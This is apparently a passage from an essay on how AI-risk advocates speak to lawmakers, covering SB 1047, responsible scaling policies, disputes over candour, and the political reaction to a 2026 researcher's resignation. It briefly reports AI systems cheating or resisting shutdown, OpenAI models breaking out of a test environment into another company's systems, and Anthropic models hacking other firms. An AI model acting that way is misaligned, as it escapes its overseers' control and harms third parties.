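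One of the bill's drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that Soares's advice had been dead wrong. The drafter thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been watered down a little more. Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He cited Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Both men were talking about AI as an ordinary young industry. Soares thought this showed that politicians had not understood that anyone was worried about extinction.

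Neither of them was being unreasonable, because a failure like this is about equally likely on either theory. Suppose an observer begins with a 20 per cent probability that bluntness works better than caution in politics, which is odds of 1 to 4. To update on new evidence, the observer multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if bluntness works better) ÷ P(evidence if caution works better)

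The probabilities in this table are invented, and each row starts again from 20 per cent.

| Evidence | Probability if bluntness works better | Probability if caution works better | Likelihood ratio | New probability that bluntness works better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mildly worded bill fails | 60% | 60% | 1 | 20% |
| Opponents discuss the bill as red tape for an ordinary industry | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 25% |
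| A bill that openly cites extinction passes | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |

The veto belongs in the first row. The remarks by Cruz and Vance belong in the second, though the drafter could reply that opponents of regulation talk about China and big companies whatever a bill contains. Only evidence like that in the third row would have done much to change the drafter's or Soares's mind, and SB 1047 was not the kind of bill that could provide it. Soares accepted that the episode could not settle their disagreement.

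Buck thought a stronger bill would have been less likely to pass because it would have been easier to attack. He asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares clarified that he had wanted a bill built around extinction, not the same bill with more restrictions. He recalled telling the drafters that this would make the bill less likely to pass but do more good for the public conversation, though he allowed that hindsight might be distorting his memory. They disagreed partly about the bill's purpose, since the drafter wanted a law and Soares would have accepted a lower chance of getting one in exchange for a public debate about extinction.

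He also thought SB 1047 had done some harm by implying that annual reports could largely solve the problem and that nobody who mentioned extinction could be taken seriously. Buck disagreed and thought the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

The drafter later told Soares that the endorsements for the book were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window. But they still weren't sure that the bill should have been bolder, because something that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. Another commenter's team had met heavy resistance in 2023 to printing the word "extinction", and even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), in a report. By 2025 the commenter saw whole government offices taking the subject seriously, and gave most of the credit to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast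 the arrival of superintelligence.

### What persuades lawmakers

Buck thought the Overton window in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares agreed in part, but gave three reasons to doubt that this was the main cause. Congressional staff had already been receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023. The dinner took place before o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, and before the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington. And stories about AI systems cheating or resisting shutdown seemed to him to persuade officials at least as much as gains in ability did. He suspected that much of the shift came from people showing members of Congress these results and speaking bluntly about them.

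ControlAI's blunt briefings of lawmakers are the most direct test so far of whether bluntness widens what can be discussed. The support of more than 110 British lawmakers is better evidence than private praise, because lawmakers who sign up risk their reputations. It also shows that frank talk about extinction doesn't frighten off every mainstream politician, which some critics of the op-ed had feared it would.

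The American results are harder to interpret because they only count briefings, and a person can attend a briefing without changing their mind. In both countries, the lawmakers most willing to hear about extinction were probably already the most sympathetic. ControlAI's totals also don't include a comparison with similar lawmakers who heard a milder pitch, so they can't show that bluntness won more support than caution would have. And since AI was improving throughout the campaign, Buck's explanation could account for some of the signatures.

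Someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI's global organisation offered a rough comparison from recruiting the public. They had expected people to join over other complaints about AI and then come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, "literally" nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. This person now thinks PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does. When PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments, its signs and speeches gave extinction as a major reason to care.

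The artists may have wanted protection for their work and seen no use in a pause, and nobody offered the same group a message about extinction. Still, the episode counts against the assumption that a milder message always reaches more people. Another LessWrong member described two ways campaigners can fail. They can lose the argument because they sound ridiculous, or the argument may never happen because politicians have other things to do. Boldness makes the first failure more likely and the second less likely, and this member thought being ignored was the greater danger in 2025.

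### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 an AI researcher's warning got more attention than any before it. Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September (Hajdari, *A gamble with our lives*, 2026). He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight (Associated Press, *Gambling with our lives*, 2026).

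Coxon said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also said that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but told him privately that they were afraid, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The Overton window argument depends on this kind of disclosure, in which someone tells the public what other insiders believe.

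Some of those insiders then confirmed Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two other safety researchers at the company, also backed the account. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had left two months before any of his shares vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value. This protected him against the usual suspicion that such warnings are advertising.

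By the following afternoon politicians from both parties were responding. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* quoted Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, who said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Soares had cited Cruz in 2025 as a senator who talked about AI as an ordinary industry, and had noted that Cruz was rather dismissive when asking Elon Musk about killer robots. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

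Congress was already concerned about rogue AI before most of its members had heard of Coxon. Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Ted Lieu was renewing his push for a "kill switch" bill that dated from July. On 10 August, members of the House had written to Amodei about three incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked into other companies. In the letter, posted on Rep. Greg Casar's website, they called for oversight hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails. When Casar (2026) wrote again, he was still pressing for full answers and the logs.

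The August letter was about cybersecurity, negligence and national security, but in September senators spoke openly about AI killing people on a vast scale. Coxon probably changed what many politicians were willing to say more than he changed the policies they wanted.

### Why this warning and not the earlier ones

More senior people had issued similar warnings that reached far fewer people. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares several of these warnings.

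| Date | Who | What they said | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate, on leaving Google | Put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent | No comparable count |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
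| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | More than 100 million views within days |

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the sentence he quotes from it is a complaint about a company's priorities. Sharma's warning was graver but vague. Coxon was blunter than either because he said who might die and when, and this may have helped. But bluntness can't be the whole explanation, because Yudkowsky told TIME's readers in 2023 that everyone on Earth would probably die, and senators did not quickly agree.

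Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to opposition to data centres. Three sets of polls found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. In the first quarter of that year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion. By September, 64 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. Many people therefore already disliked the industry when Coxon accused it of risking their lives. But anger about electricity bills gives people no particular reason to believe in a risk of extinction, so this opposition better explains why the audience was willing to listen than what senators went on to say.

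Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, gave more weight to what AI had recently done. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and thought that recent events had dried it. Over the summer, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also produced what Lambert called a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. His account fits Buck's view that capabilities move the window, and it also explains why politicians were already writing letters in August. It still leaves room for Coxon to have had an effect, since a warning was needed to set off the reaction.

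Chance probably determined much of the size of the reaction. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describe an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. In a related process, an *information cascade*, people stop relying on their own judgement and copy those who spoke before them. Either can start because of something as trivial as when a post went up or which accounts first shared it. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the 100 million views don't make Coxon more likely to be right than Hinton. The views also don't show that anyone who copies his wording will get the same response, because a small difference can stop a cascade. In the earlier example, a slightly more timid second senator was enough to keep the four after her silent.

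Coxon had help getting noticed. He had given the story to the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Lambert suspects that he also told AI safety groups and asked them to spread it. Lambert calls this opportunistic coordination with the media and thinks Coxon was sincere. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, is harsher. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon was worried about AI long before he joined the companies, and that an organised network with a practised media strategy promoted his resignation. If so, Coxon's story is weaker evidence that working inside a lab makes people afraid. But promotion doesn't explain the scale of the response very well, because such networks had every reason to promote the earlier resignations too, and Lambert doubts that anyone involved expected this one to spread so far.

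### What Congress did next

The political reaction was fast but produced no law that autumn. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported two days after the resignation that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that negotiators were debating whether to make companies show that they were taking reasonable precautions, a requirement much closer to SB 1047 than to a shutdown.

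Other bills also gained support, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their proposal for a federal programme to assess AI systems. They based their appeal on "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites, which suggests that the summer's incidents were at least as useful to them as Coxon's warning. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

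Everett and Gold wrote on 16 September, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026), that the chance to act before the elections was "essentially shut". By the end of the month, Cruz and his Democratic partner, Amy Klobuchar, said their talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz was frustrated but still wanted to move forward. Congress was about to leave for a long recess, so three weeks of failure is weak evidence of whether the resignation will eventually lead to a law.

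Public concern was high afterwards. In a poll published in early October, almost three in four Americans feared that AI could threaten human survival, and more than 90 per cent thought it important to set guardrails, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Without answers to the same questions from August, nobody can tell how much of that concern Coxon caused. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" risks from AI.

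The language of extinction had also spread beyond the AI safety field. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined a letter to Senate leaders about "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The Future of Life Institute and other AI safety groups signed it, but so did Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as reasons to act. They asked for binding safety standards, independent audits and protection for state laws, but not for a pause or a shutdown. Soares had warned that pairing a grave danger with a modest request would look suspicious, but these groups thought it was the best way to approach the Senate.

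## Whether people who argue for moderate policies are hiding what they believe

Soares worried that listeners would distrust a grave warning followed by a mild request. Connor Leahy and a co-author who signed as Gabe had already made a harsher charge in an October 2023 post, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They said many people in AI safety were lying, because they privately wanted to stop AI development but publicly backed something much weaker.

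### The charge

Leahy and Gabe had talked about pauses and moratoriums with safety researchers, investors and politicians. They said too many of these people reasoned in the same way. These people thought it would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but that this wasn't feasible, so they would advocate something feasible instead. They thought that stating beliefs that sounded too extreme would make others take them less seriously on the feasible proposals, so they would be tactical about what they said while avoiding outright lies.

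Leahy and Gabe replied that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads other people to believe something false, whatever the speaker intends. They said many of their colleagues thought that AGI progress should already have stopped, and that otherwise there was more than a 10 per cent chance that everyone would die. But these colleagues talked much more in public about milder policies, so politicians concluded that the experts were content with those. People repeatedly told Leahy and Gabe that they were in the minority, and that most of the safety community, especially the part close to Open Philanthropy, saw an acceptable way to keep building.

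Each expert who wants a halt but recommends something milder makes it harder for others to ask for one, which is the Overton window argument in reverse. Leahy and Gabe said the companies racing to build AGI used these milder recommendations against them. They told colleagues who felt trapped by the Overton window that "YOU ARE the Overton window".

They also accused these colleagues of lying for personal gain, because staying quiet kept them on good terms with AI companies and made them seem reasonable to politicians. Leahy and Gabe accepted that people who spoke frankly would suffer for it in the short term. They thought people should be honest even when honesty seems likely to increase the risk of disaster, because deception has more side effects than people expect and junior staff copy their leaders. They wanted Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an influential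 research group, to announce together that AGI progress should stop. Safety staff at the AI companies would then repeat the message, followed by any company leaders who agreed.

### How supporters of RSPs described a moratorium

Their main example was the responsible scaling policy. The month before, ARC's evaluations team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, had published a guide to these policies, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under the guide, a company that adopts such a policy should test its models for abilities it could not handle safely, and pause if its protections are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a terrorist through making a bioweapon, the company could not deploy it, even internally, until it could stop users from getting that help. If thieves might be able to steal the model, the company would also have to stop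 developing others like it until its security improved.

An RSP is therefore a promise to pause under certain conditions, whereas Leahy and Gabe wanted companies to stop immediately. METR did allow that a company might keep going instead of pausing if its rivals' work was dangerous enough and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. But the company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe, which is the kind of blunt statement Leahy and Gabe wanted.

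Leahy and Gabe complained that supporters of RSPs presented a moratorium as the extreme option. Amodei did so in a podcast interview on 6 October 2023, when he described building as fast as possible as one extreme and stopping as the other. He had some sympathy with those who wanted to stop, but said that a pause "doesn't make much sense to me either".

The first version of METR's post called responsible scaling policies (RSPs) "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who seek moratoriums and people who think it is too early to worry. One critic wrote that METR had called the people seeking moratoriums extreme. When a reader asked where, the critic changed this to say that METR had implied they were unrealistic. Another commenter said that calling RSPs a middle ground doesn't rule out a better option, but does suggest that a pause isn't a sensible goal. A third objected to the assumption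 that compromise is best, arguing that nobody would negotiate with a murderer over how many limbs to lose.

On 26 October METR edited the post to say that RSPs had "broad appeal" and that it did not intend them to replace regulation. In a footnote, METR explained that readers had worried it would seem to be offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, even a global and reliable one. This supports part of the complaint, because if people who followed AI policy closely thought the wording could mislead, a busy official might well have misread it.

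### Whether leaving something out is lying

The most popular reply to Leahy and Gabe on the EA Forum came from a commenter called Daniel. He thought that hiding a belief could be misleading and perhaps dishonest, but that people don't usually call it a lie. He accused Leahy and Gabe of choosing a loaded word so that their opponents would have to defend themselves against it. Another member, Alex, complained that people often criticise the style of an unpopular argument to avoid engaging with its substance. Daniel answered that he would have said nothing if Leahy and Gabe had made the same argument in plainer terms.

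Gabe defended the definition in a follow-up post, *on lies and liars*. Under this definition, people lie when they communicate "anti-information", which predictably makes others more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks, including by omission or misdirection. Gabe conceded that people can lie by accident, that lying in a bluffing game is harmless, and that lying to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding is justified. Gabe used "liar" only for someone with a predictable pattern of lying. Gabe didn't want people to exclude or insult liars, but did want lying to have consequences for them.

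Because the definition doesn't depend on what the speaker knows or intends, it also covers a researcher who sincerely but wrongly believes that AI is safe and makes other people more wrong by persuading them. Gabe accepts something close to this, writing that an honest person can "consistently lie" by repeating the convenient arguments of a dishonest group. But most people use the word "liar" to accuse someone of acting in bad faith. Meeting a definition that includes sincere people doesn't show that someone did so, let alone for personal gain.

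*Deep Honesty*, an EA Forum essay, offers less loaded terms. Someone who never says anything they know to be false has "shallow honesty", even if they choose which truths to tell to get a result. Listeners can trust that such a person isn't literally lying, but still have to work out what the person believes. The colleagues whom Leahy and Gabe described had shallow honesty by their own account. Both sides could agree on that and still argue about whether experts owe the public more than shallow honesty when the subject is human extinction.

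One commenter thought the argument over the word "lie" mattered less than what company leaders had told the US Senate. At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to the effect on jobs, and Altman's reply was about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, objected that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. When asked again, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". The commenter called this a lie of omission. Altman's answer is a stronger example of omission than an essay about responsible scaling policies that doesn't mention a halt, because a lawmaker had asked him directly about his worst fear.

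### Openly asking for second best

Daniel also objected to calling it dishonest to advocate a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour might campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Daniel thought this was honest, unless the campaigner was dishonest elsewhere about preferring $20. Similarly, a person could think that a perfect society would pause AI development, but that it made more sense to promote RSPs in this one. Another commenter, who worked in animal advocacy, doubted that other social movements would have achieved anything if they had refused to compromise.

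Two prominent supporters of RSPs took this position openly the same month. One was Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the thinking behind RSPs. Leahy and Gabe had called his silence the loudest of all, but an EA Forum member pointed out that Christiano published his views on a pause the same day the forum discussed their post.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano wrote that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause, including on the production of some computing hardware, would reduce the risk further than RSPs could, and that in an ideal world the safest thing would be to pause immediately. He thought very good RSPs might cut the risk to a tenth, but private companies could still be imposing a 1 per cent risk of extinction. People could reasonably say that was not "responsible", so he thought the policies might need a different name.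 He supported RSPs because a global pause would be costly and hard to achieve, and because he expected them to make regulation easier. He would have had serious reservations if he had expected them to make it harder.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy was even more explicit in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built advanced AI soon in roughly the current way. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would impose a global pause, perhaps for decades. He called RSPs a compromise with people who disagreed, and said that supporters of RSPs should be open about such views so that nobody mistook RSPs for a better alternative to regulation. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. A reader still wondered how much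 this had influenced his support for RSPs, and Karnofsky later joined Anthropic.

Karnofsky's position differs from the minimum wage example because he thought a partial pause might be worse than none, whereas a wage of $15 takes workers most of the way to $20. If governments banned large training runs but let companies keep improving their chips and algorithms, progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Cautious developers might also stop while reckless ones found loopholes. He thought that a moratorium passed by the US Congress with broad public support would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at first, but that one based on executive orders that the next president might cancel would be bad. He therefore did not campaign for a pause, both because he doubted he could get the kind he wanted and because he feared getting a worse kind instead.

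Leahy and Gabe had said that anyone who wanted a halt could easily prove them wrong by saying so in public. Karnofsky did almost that. Christiano came close, though he also thought the current risk was low enough for companies to continue if they had a good plan for detecting and responding to danger. Someone who had helped draft the testing methods in Anthropic's policy commented under Christiano's post that, if it were up to them, nobody would be scaling up current systems. Leahy and Gabe were right that some supporters of RSPs would have preferred a halt, but wrong to suggest that these people were determined to hide it. Karnofsky said he was writing partly because several people had asked him to be explicit, so the pressure probably helped.

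### What the defence requires a speaker to disclose

Readers of Christiano's post disagreed about how prominently experts should mention the ideal policy. One wanted people to say loudly and publicly that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) meant taking huge risks because politicians would not coordinate. Another wanted experts to be clear about the danger, but thought that requiring them to endorse the most extreme solution would become a purity test. This second reader compared it to requiring every climate scientist to say that ending capitalism would solve climate change.

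A third reader replied that experts can say a global pause would solve the problem without recommending that anyone campaign for it, and can name the policy they think more practical in the same statement. The reader thought such statements belonged in METR's post, every RSP and detailed regulatory proposals, but not on bumper stickers. The reader wanted everyone with significant influence over policy to know that many experts considered a pause ideal and doubted only whether governments could achieve it in the right form.

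That standard is sensible, and stricter than Daniel's. Lawmakers can guess that a union asking for $15 an hour would like more, but few could guess that someone recommending safety tests for AI would rather stop the whole industry. Speakers who rely on the second-best defence should therefore tell the people they advise that they would prefer a halt, and how much danger they expect to remain if everyone follows the milder policy. If they say this only on a forum that officials never read, the officials will still be misled.

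Experts who ask for less than a halt should also explain why. If they think a halt would backfire, they are giving a lawmaker a reason to oppose one, but if they think Congress would never pass one, they are predicting the lawmaker's own behaviour, and the lawmaker may be able to prove them wrong.

Someone who argues for a moderate policy should disclose any money or family ties that might affect their advice, and give a straight answer if asked whether the policy is enough. They don't have to campaign for a halt or call for one at the start of every speech. One critic of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) said they would have been more sympathetic if supporters had simply said that a moratorium would be great and that RSPs might be nice in the meantime. A supporter who wrote *RSPs are pauses done right* replied that they were very happy to see people push for stronger measures, and only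 wanted to help them focus on more concrete ones.

### The exchange of spring 2026

The argument started again in spring 2026, when someone asked Rob Bensinger of MIRI what bad things effective altruists had done about AI. Bensinger thought it only about 55 per cent likely that their overall effect on the risk had been good. In a post on X, he accused Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" of playing down the danger to avoid looking alarmist and to have influence later. He also said they demanded proof before accepting that alignment might be unsolvable, but assumed without proof that governments could not cooperate. In his view, society depends on experts "blurting out their views", and ordinary scientists would have been more open about their fears.

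Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, answered with a list of public statements. Karnofsky had published a p(doom) of 50 per cent, called the situation terrifying, and said that if everyone agreed with him they would probably pause. Amodei had put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, wished there were five or ten more years before AGI, and, in a January 2026 essay, urged humanity to wake up. They had not said that every strategy except a pause was hopeless, but Alexander thought this was because they didn't believe it.

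Alexander then accused MIRI and some PauseAI members of undermining allies. He thought the field should try many desperate strategies at once, and these people were, in his view, sabotaging all the other strategies to force everyone into their own. In theory he supported their campaign for a pause, but he said he felt like "a chump trying to cooperate while you're defecting". He also blamed MIRI for putting audiences off.

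Buck Shlegeris, the safety researcher who had argued with Soares about how to talk to officials, thought both men were badly confused about who believed what. He said that Bensinger hardly knew the people at Open Philanthropy who had worked on AI risk, and that they had never pressed Shlegeris to play down his concerns. He thought some of the criticism applied more fairly to Anthropic's leaders. But he believed that Amodei sincerely put the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5 per cent, an estimate Shlegeris considered indefensible.

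Shlegeris also thought Alexander was wrong to see a plan to undermine allies. He believed that Bensinger and Yudkowsky often said false things about effective altruists, but out of anger, and that MIRI spent very little of its effort on this. Critics of other people's strategies usually thought the strategies were bad or the people carrying them out were corrupt.

Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. Bensinger apologised for lumping together people with different views, but not for criticising Anthropic. He said he had worded those people's views to highlight the flaws, hoping to wake some people up after years of milder conversations had failed. This wording was itself a tactical choice, and it led to an argument about whether his summary was fair.

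Alexander's 25 per cent and Shlegeris's 5 per cent may both be accurate. Amodei's figure covered any very bad outcome, and Alexander thought Amodei saw a fairly high risk of something like a permanent dictatorship. Shlegeris was estimating only the risk from misaligned AI. Someone who heard only the larger figure might think Amodei was close to MIRI's position, when he is far from it.

### Bensinger's test

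Bensinger was not satisfied with Alexander's quotations, because a determined reader can find a frightening statement from almost anyone who works on AI. He proposed looking at the average statement from Anthropic, giving more weight to those that the company tries hardest to make visible, and asking whether this would properly inform someone who knew nothing about the danger. As a formula:

average candour = sum of (prominence × candour) ÷ sum of prominence

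Amodei's 25 per cent estimate does poorly on this test. Bensinger pointed out that Amodei gave the number on stage because an interviewer asked for it. Anthropic did not put it in a banner on its front page or ask readers to write to Congress about it. Amodei had also told lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant", although he expected very powerful AI within years. The phrase "really, really badly" would not tell most listeners that he might mean billions of deaths.

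A hypothetical example illustrates how much the prominence of a company's statements matters. Each statement has a score out of 10 for how well it would inform a newcomer about the danger, and a share of the company's total publicity.

| Statement | Share of publicity | Candour out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Product launch on the front page | 60% | 1 |
| Testimony to lawmakers | 30% | 3 |
| Chief executive's answer in an interview | 10% | 8 |

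Someone looking for the most candid quotation would give the company 8. The plain average is 4, and the weighted average is 2.3. If the company kept the same wording but swapped the amount of publicity it gave the launch and the interview, its weighted average would rise to 5.8.

Bensinger's test is a good answer to selective quotation, but it doesn't show whether a speaker is hiding anything. If Amodei puts the risk from misalignment below 5 per cent, a front-page banner saying that AI will probably kill everyone would misrepresent his views. He might warn people less strongly than Bensinger would like because he is less worried. To detect concealment, a reader would have to compare the weighted average with the speaker's beliefs rather than their own.

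The result can also change over time. Amodei called for slower AI progress in his own essay in September 2026, not in reply to an interviewer, so the essay would count for much more than the number he gave on stage.

### Muehlhauser's reply to Yudkowsky

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, had already answered a similar accusation from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had suggested that effective altruists call the danger worrying but hard to predict largely because that is what they can say in polite company. Speaking only for himself, Muehlhauser said he had believed since 2010, based on his own reasoning, that if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose most of their power.

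Muehlhauser called this his "inside view". When he also considered the opinions of others who had studied the question, and how badly people tend to predict unfamiliar technologies, he became more agnostic and did not always think disaster was more likely than not. He said he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how confident anyone could be about such things, and much less over what they felt able to say in public.

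A person like Muehlhauser could therefore sound much milder than Yudkowsky without hiding anything. But he has two honest answers to the question of how dangerous superintelligence is. Officials who hear only the more agnostic answer won't learn that his own arguments point to disaster, and those who hear only his inside view won't know how little he trusts it. He gave both answers, though in a forum post that few officials were likely to see.

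Muehlhauser thought people with Yudkowsky's views should argue for them loudly and repeatedly, because he saw a lack of political will as the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. But he also said that most concrete progress, including RSPs and export controls on chips, came from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes.

### Which parts of the quarrel evidence could settle

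Part of this dispute is about definitions. Leahy and Gabe can call an omission a lie, and Daniel can call it misleading, without disagreeing about what anybody said or believed. Similarly, Leahy and Gabe used "defecting" for people who kept quiet about wanting a halt, while Alexander used it for people who attacked their allies.

A LessWrong commenter called Zack explained this with the Nash demand game, in which two players each ask for a percentage of a pie. Both get what they asked for if the requests add up to 100 or less, and otherwise neither gets anything. Splits of 50–50 and 35–65 are both stable, because neither player can gain by changing only their own request. The rules don't determine which split is fair. If each player thinks they deserve 65 per cent, each will think the other is being greedy.

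Part of the dispute is about facts, including what people privately believe. One EA Forum member asked Leahy and Gabe whether most people at Open Philanthropy, or on the companies' safety teams, agreed with the statement they were supposedly hiding. The member worried that people would start to treat genuine disagreement as dishonesty. Suppose an organisation has 100 employees, of whom 60 privately want a halt and 15 of those have said so in public. An outsider sees 85 people who haven't called for a halt, but can't tell the 45 who privately want one from the 40 who don't.

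An anonymous survey could distinguish people who sincerely favor moderate policies from those who privately want more drastic ones. It would have to describe a specific policy, such as an enforced worldwide pause starting now, because many people would support that but oppose a pause in one country. It should also ask whether respondents had stated their view in public and, if not, why. Coxon claims that executives told him privately they were afraid, and some of his colleagues confirmed this. That suggests a gap between private and public views at Anthropic, but it doesn't show how large the gap is or how many of those people want a halt.

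Searching old writings is less reliable. During the 2026 exchange, one commenter remembered a former Open Philanthropy researcher saying things similar to the views Bensinger had described. Another commenter doubted this and asked ChatGPT to search the researcher's work. ChatGPT found no direct endorsement, only caveats such as a request not to share a draft report widely. The two commenters had never agreed on what would count as evidence, so they couldn't agree on whether this supported the accusation.

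Researchers could also test whether support for RSPs misleads officials. They could show one group of legislative staff METR's original post and another group the edited version, then ask both what they think METR's experts would say about a global pause. If both groups gave the same answers, the original wording probably did little harm. If readers of the original were more likely to say that the experts opposed a pause, Leahy and Gabe would have good evidence for the most important part of their charge.

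People also disagree about whether anyone loses funding for speaking candidly. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Coefficient Giving's funding decisions were largely meant to punish people who did not communicate as strategically as its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, wanted. Another commenter disputed this summary but thought it was bad that the funder had stopped supporting Habryka's organisation. Muehlhauser had earlier shared a list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had publicly criticised AI companies. He corrected it after a reader noticed that it included journalists at a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded.

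The list shows that some people could criticise AI companies and keep their funding, but Habryka was talking about criticism and bluntness that embarrassed the funder. Testing his claim would require the funder's records, including rejected applications and the reasons for rejection. Those records could show whether groups that spoke bluntly lost grants more often than more cautious groups whose work was similar in kind and quality.

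## Whether drastic statements discredit allies and help opponents

A funder that drops an outspoken group may only be protecting its own reputation, but it may also believe that one group's blunt statements keep every other group from being heard. Critics of such statements have argued this since the TIME op-ed. They usually treat three kinds of harm as one, though each has different causes and would leave different evidence.

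Audiences may lump together all people who worry about AI. A moderate would lose a meeting with a Senate aide this way only if the aide had come across someone else's drastic statement, assumed that the moderate agreed with it, and trusted the moderate less as a result.

Opponents may quote a drastic statement to argue against a modest bill. This matters only if the quotation sways an undecided lawmaker and the opponents had no other argument that would have worked as well.

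Predictions may also fail, and listeners may then ignore the next warning, even from someone who never made the prediction.

A speaker can cause any one of these harms without the others. For example, someone who never predicts a date can still give opponents a damaging quotation, and a mildly worded forecast can still be wrong.

### Whether audiences lump worried people together

In 2023 an EA Forum member argued that lumping together everyone who warned about AI would become less of a problem as more people spoke up. When newspapers had run only a few articles on extinction from AI, one person could shape how readers saw everyone who feared it. But by the time of Yudkowsky's op-ed, Geoffrey Hinton, Gary Marcus, Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari were also talking about the risks of AI. The member expected credibility to become "highly unevenly distributed" among them, so a reader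 who dismissed Yudkowsky might still listen to Hinton. The member neither expected the field to agree on a common message nor thought it should.

This argument depends on each speaker getting a smaller share of attention as the number of speakers grows. If listeners hear each speaker equally and judge the field by the average, one drastic speaker among five accounts for a fifth of their impression, and one among a hundred accounts for 1 per cent. But if journalists give the drastic speaker half of their coverage, that person accounts for half of the impression however many others there are.

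By autumn 2026, the issue was getting much wider attention. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed slower development in a single day in September. Some critics judged the labs' leaders individually. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but did not want him setting the rules, because Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf distrusted Amodei because of his business interests, not because of anything MIRI had said.

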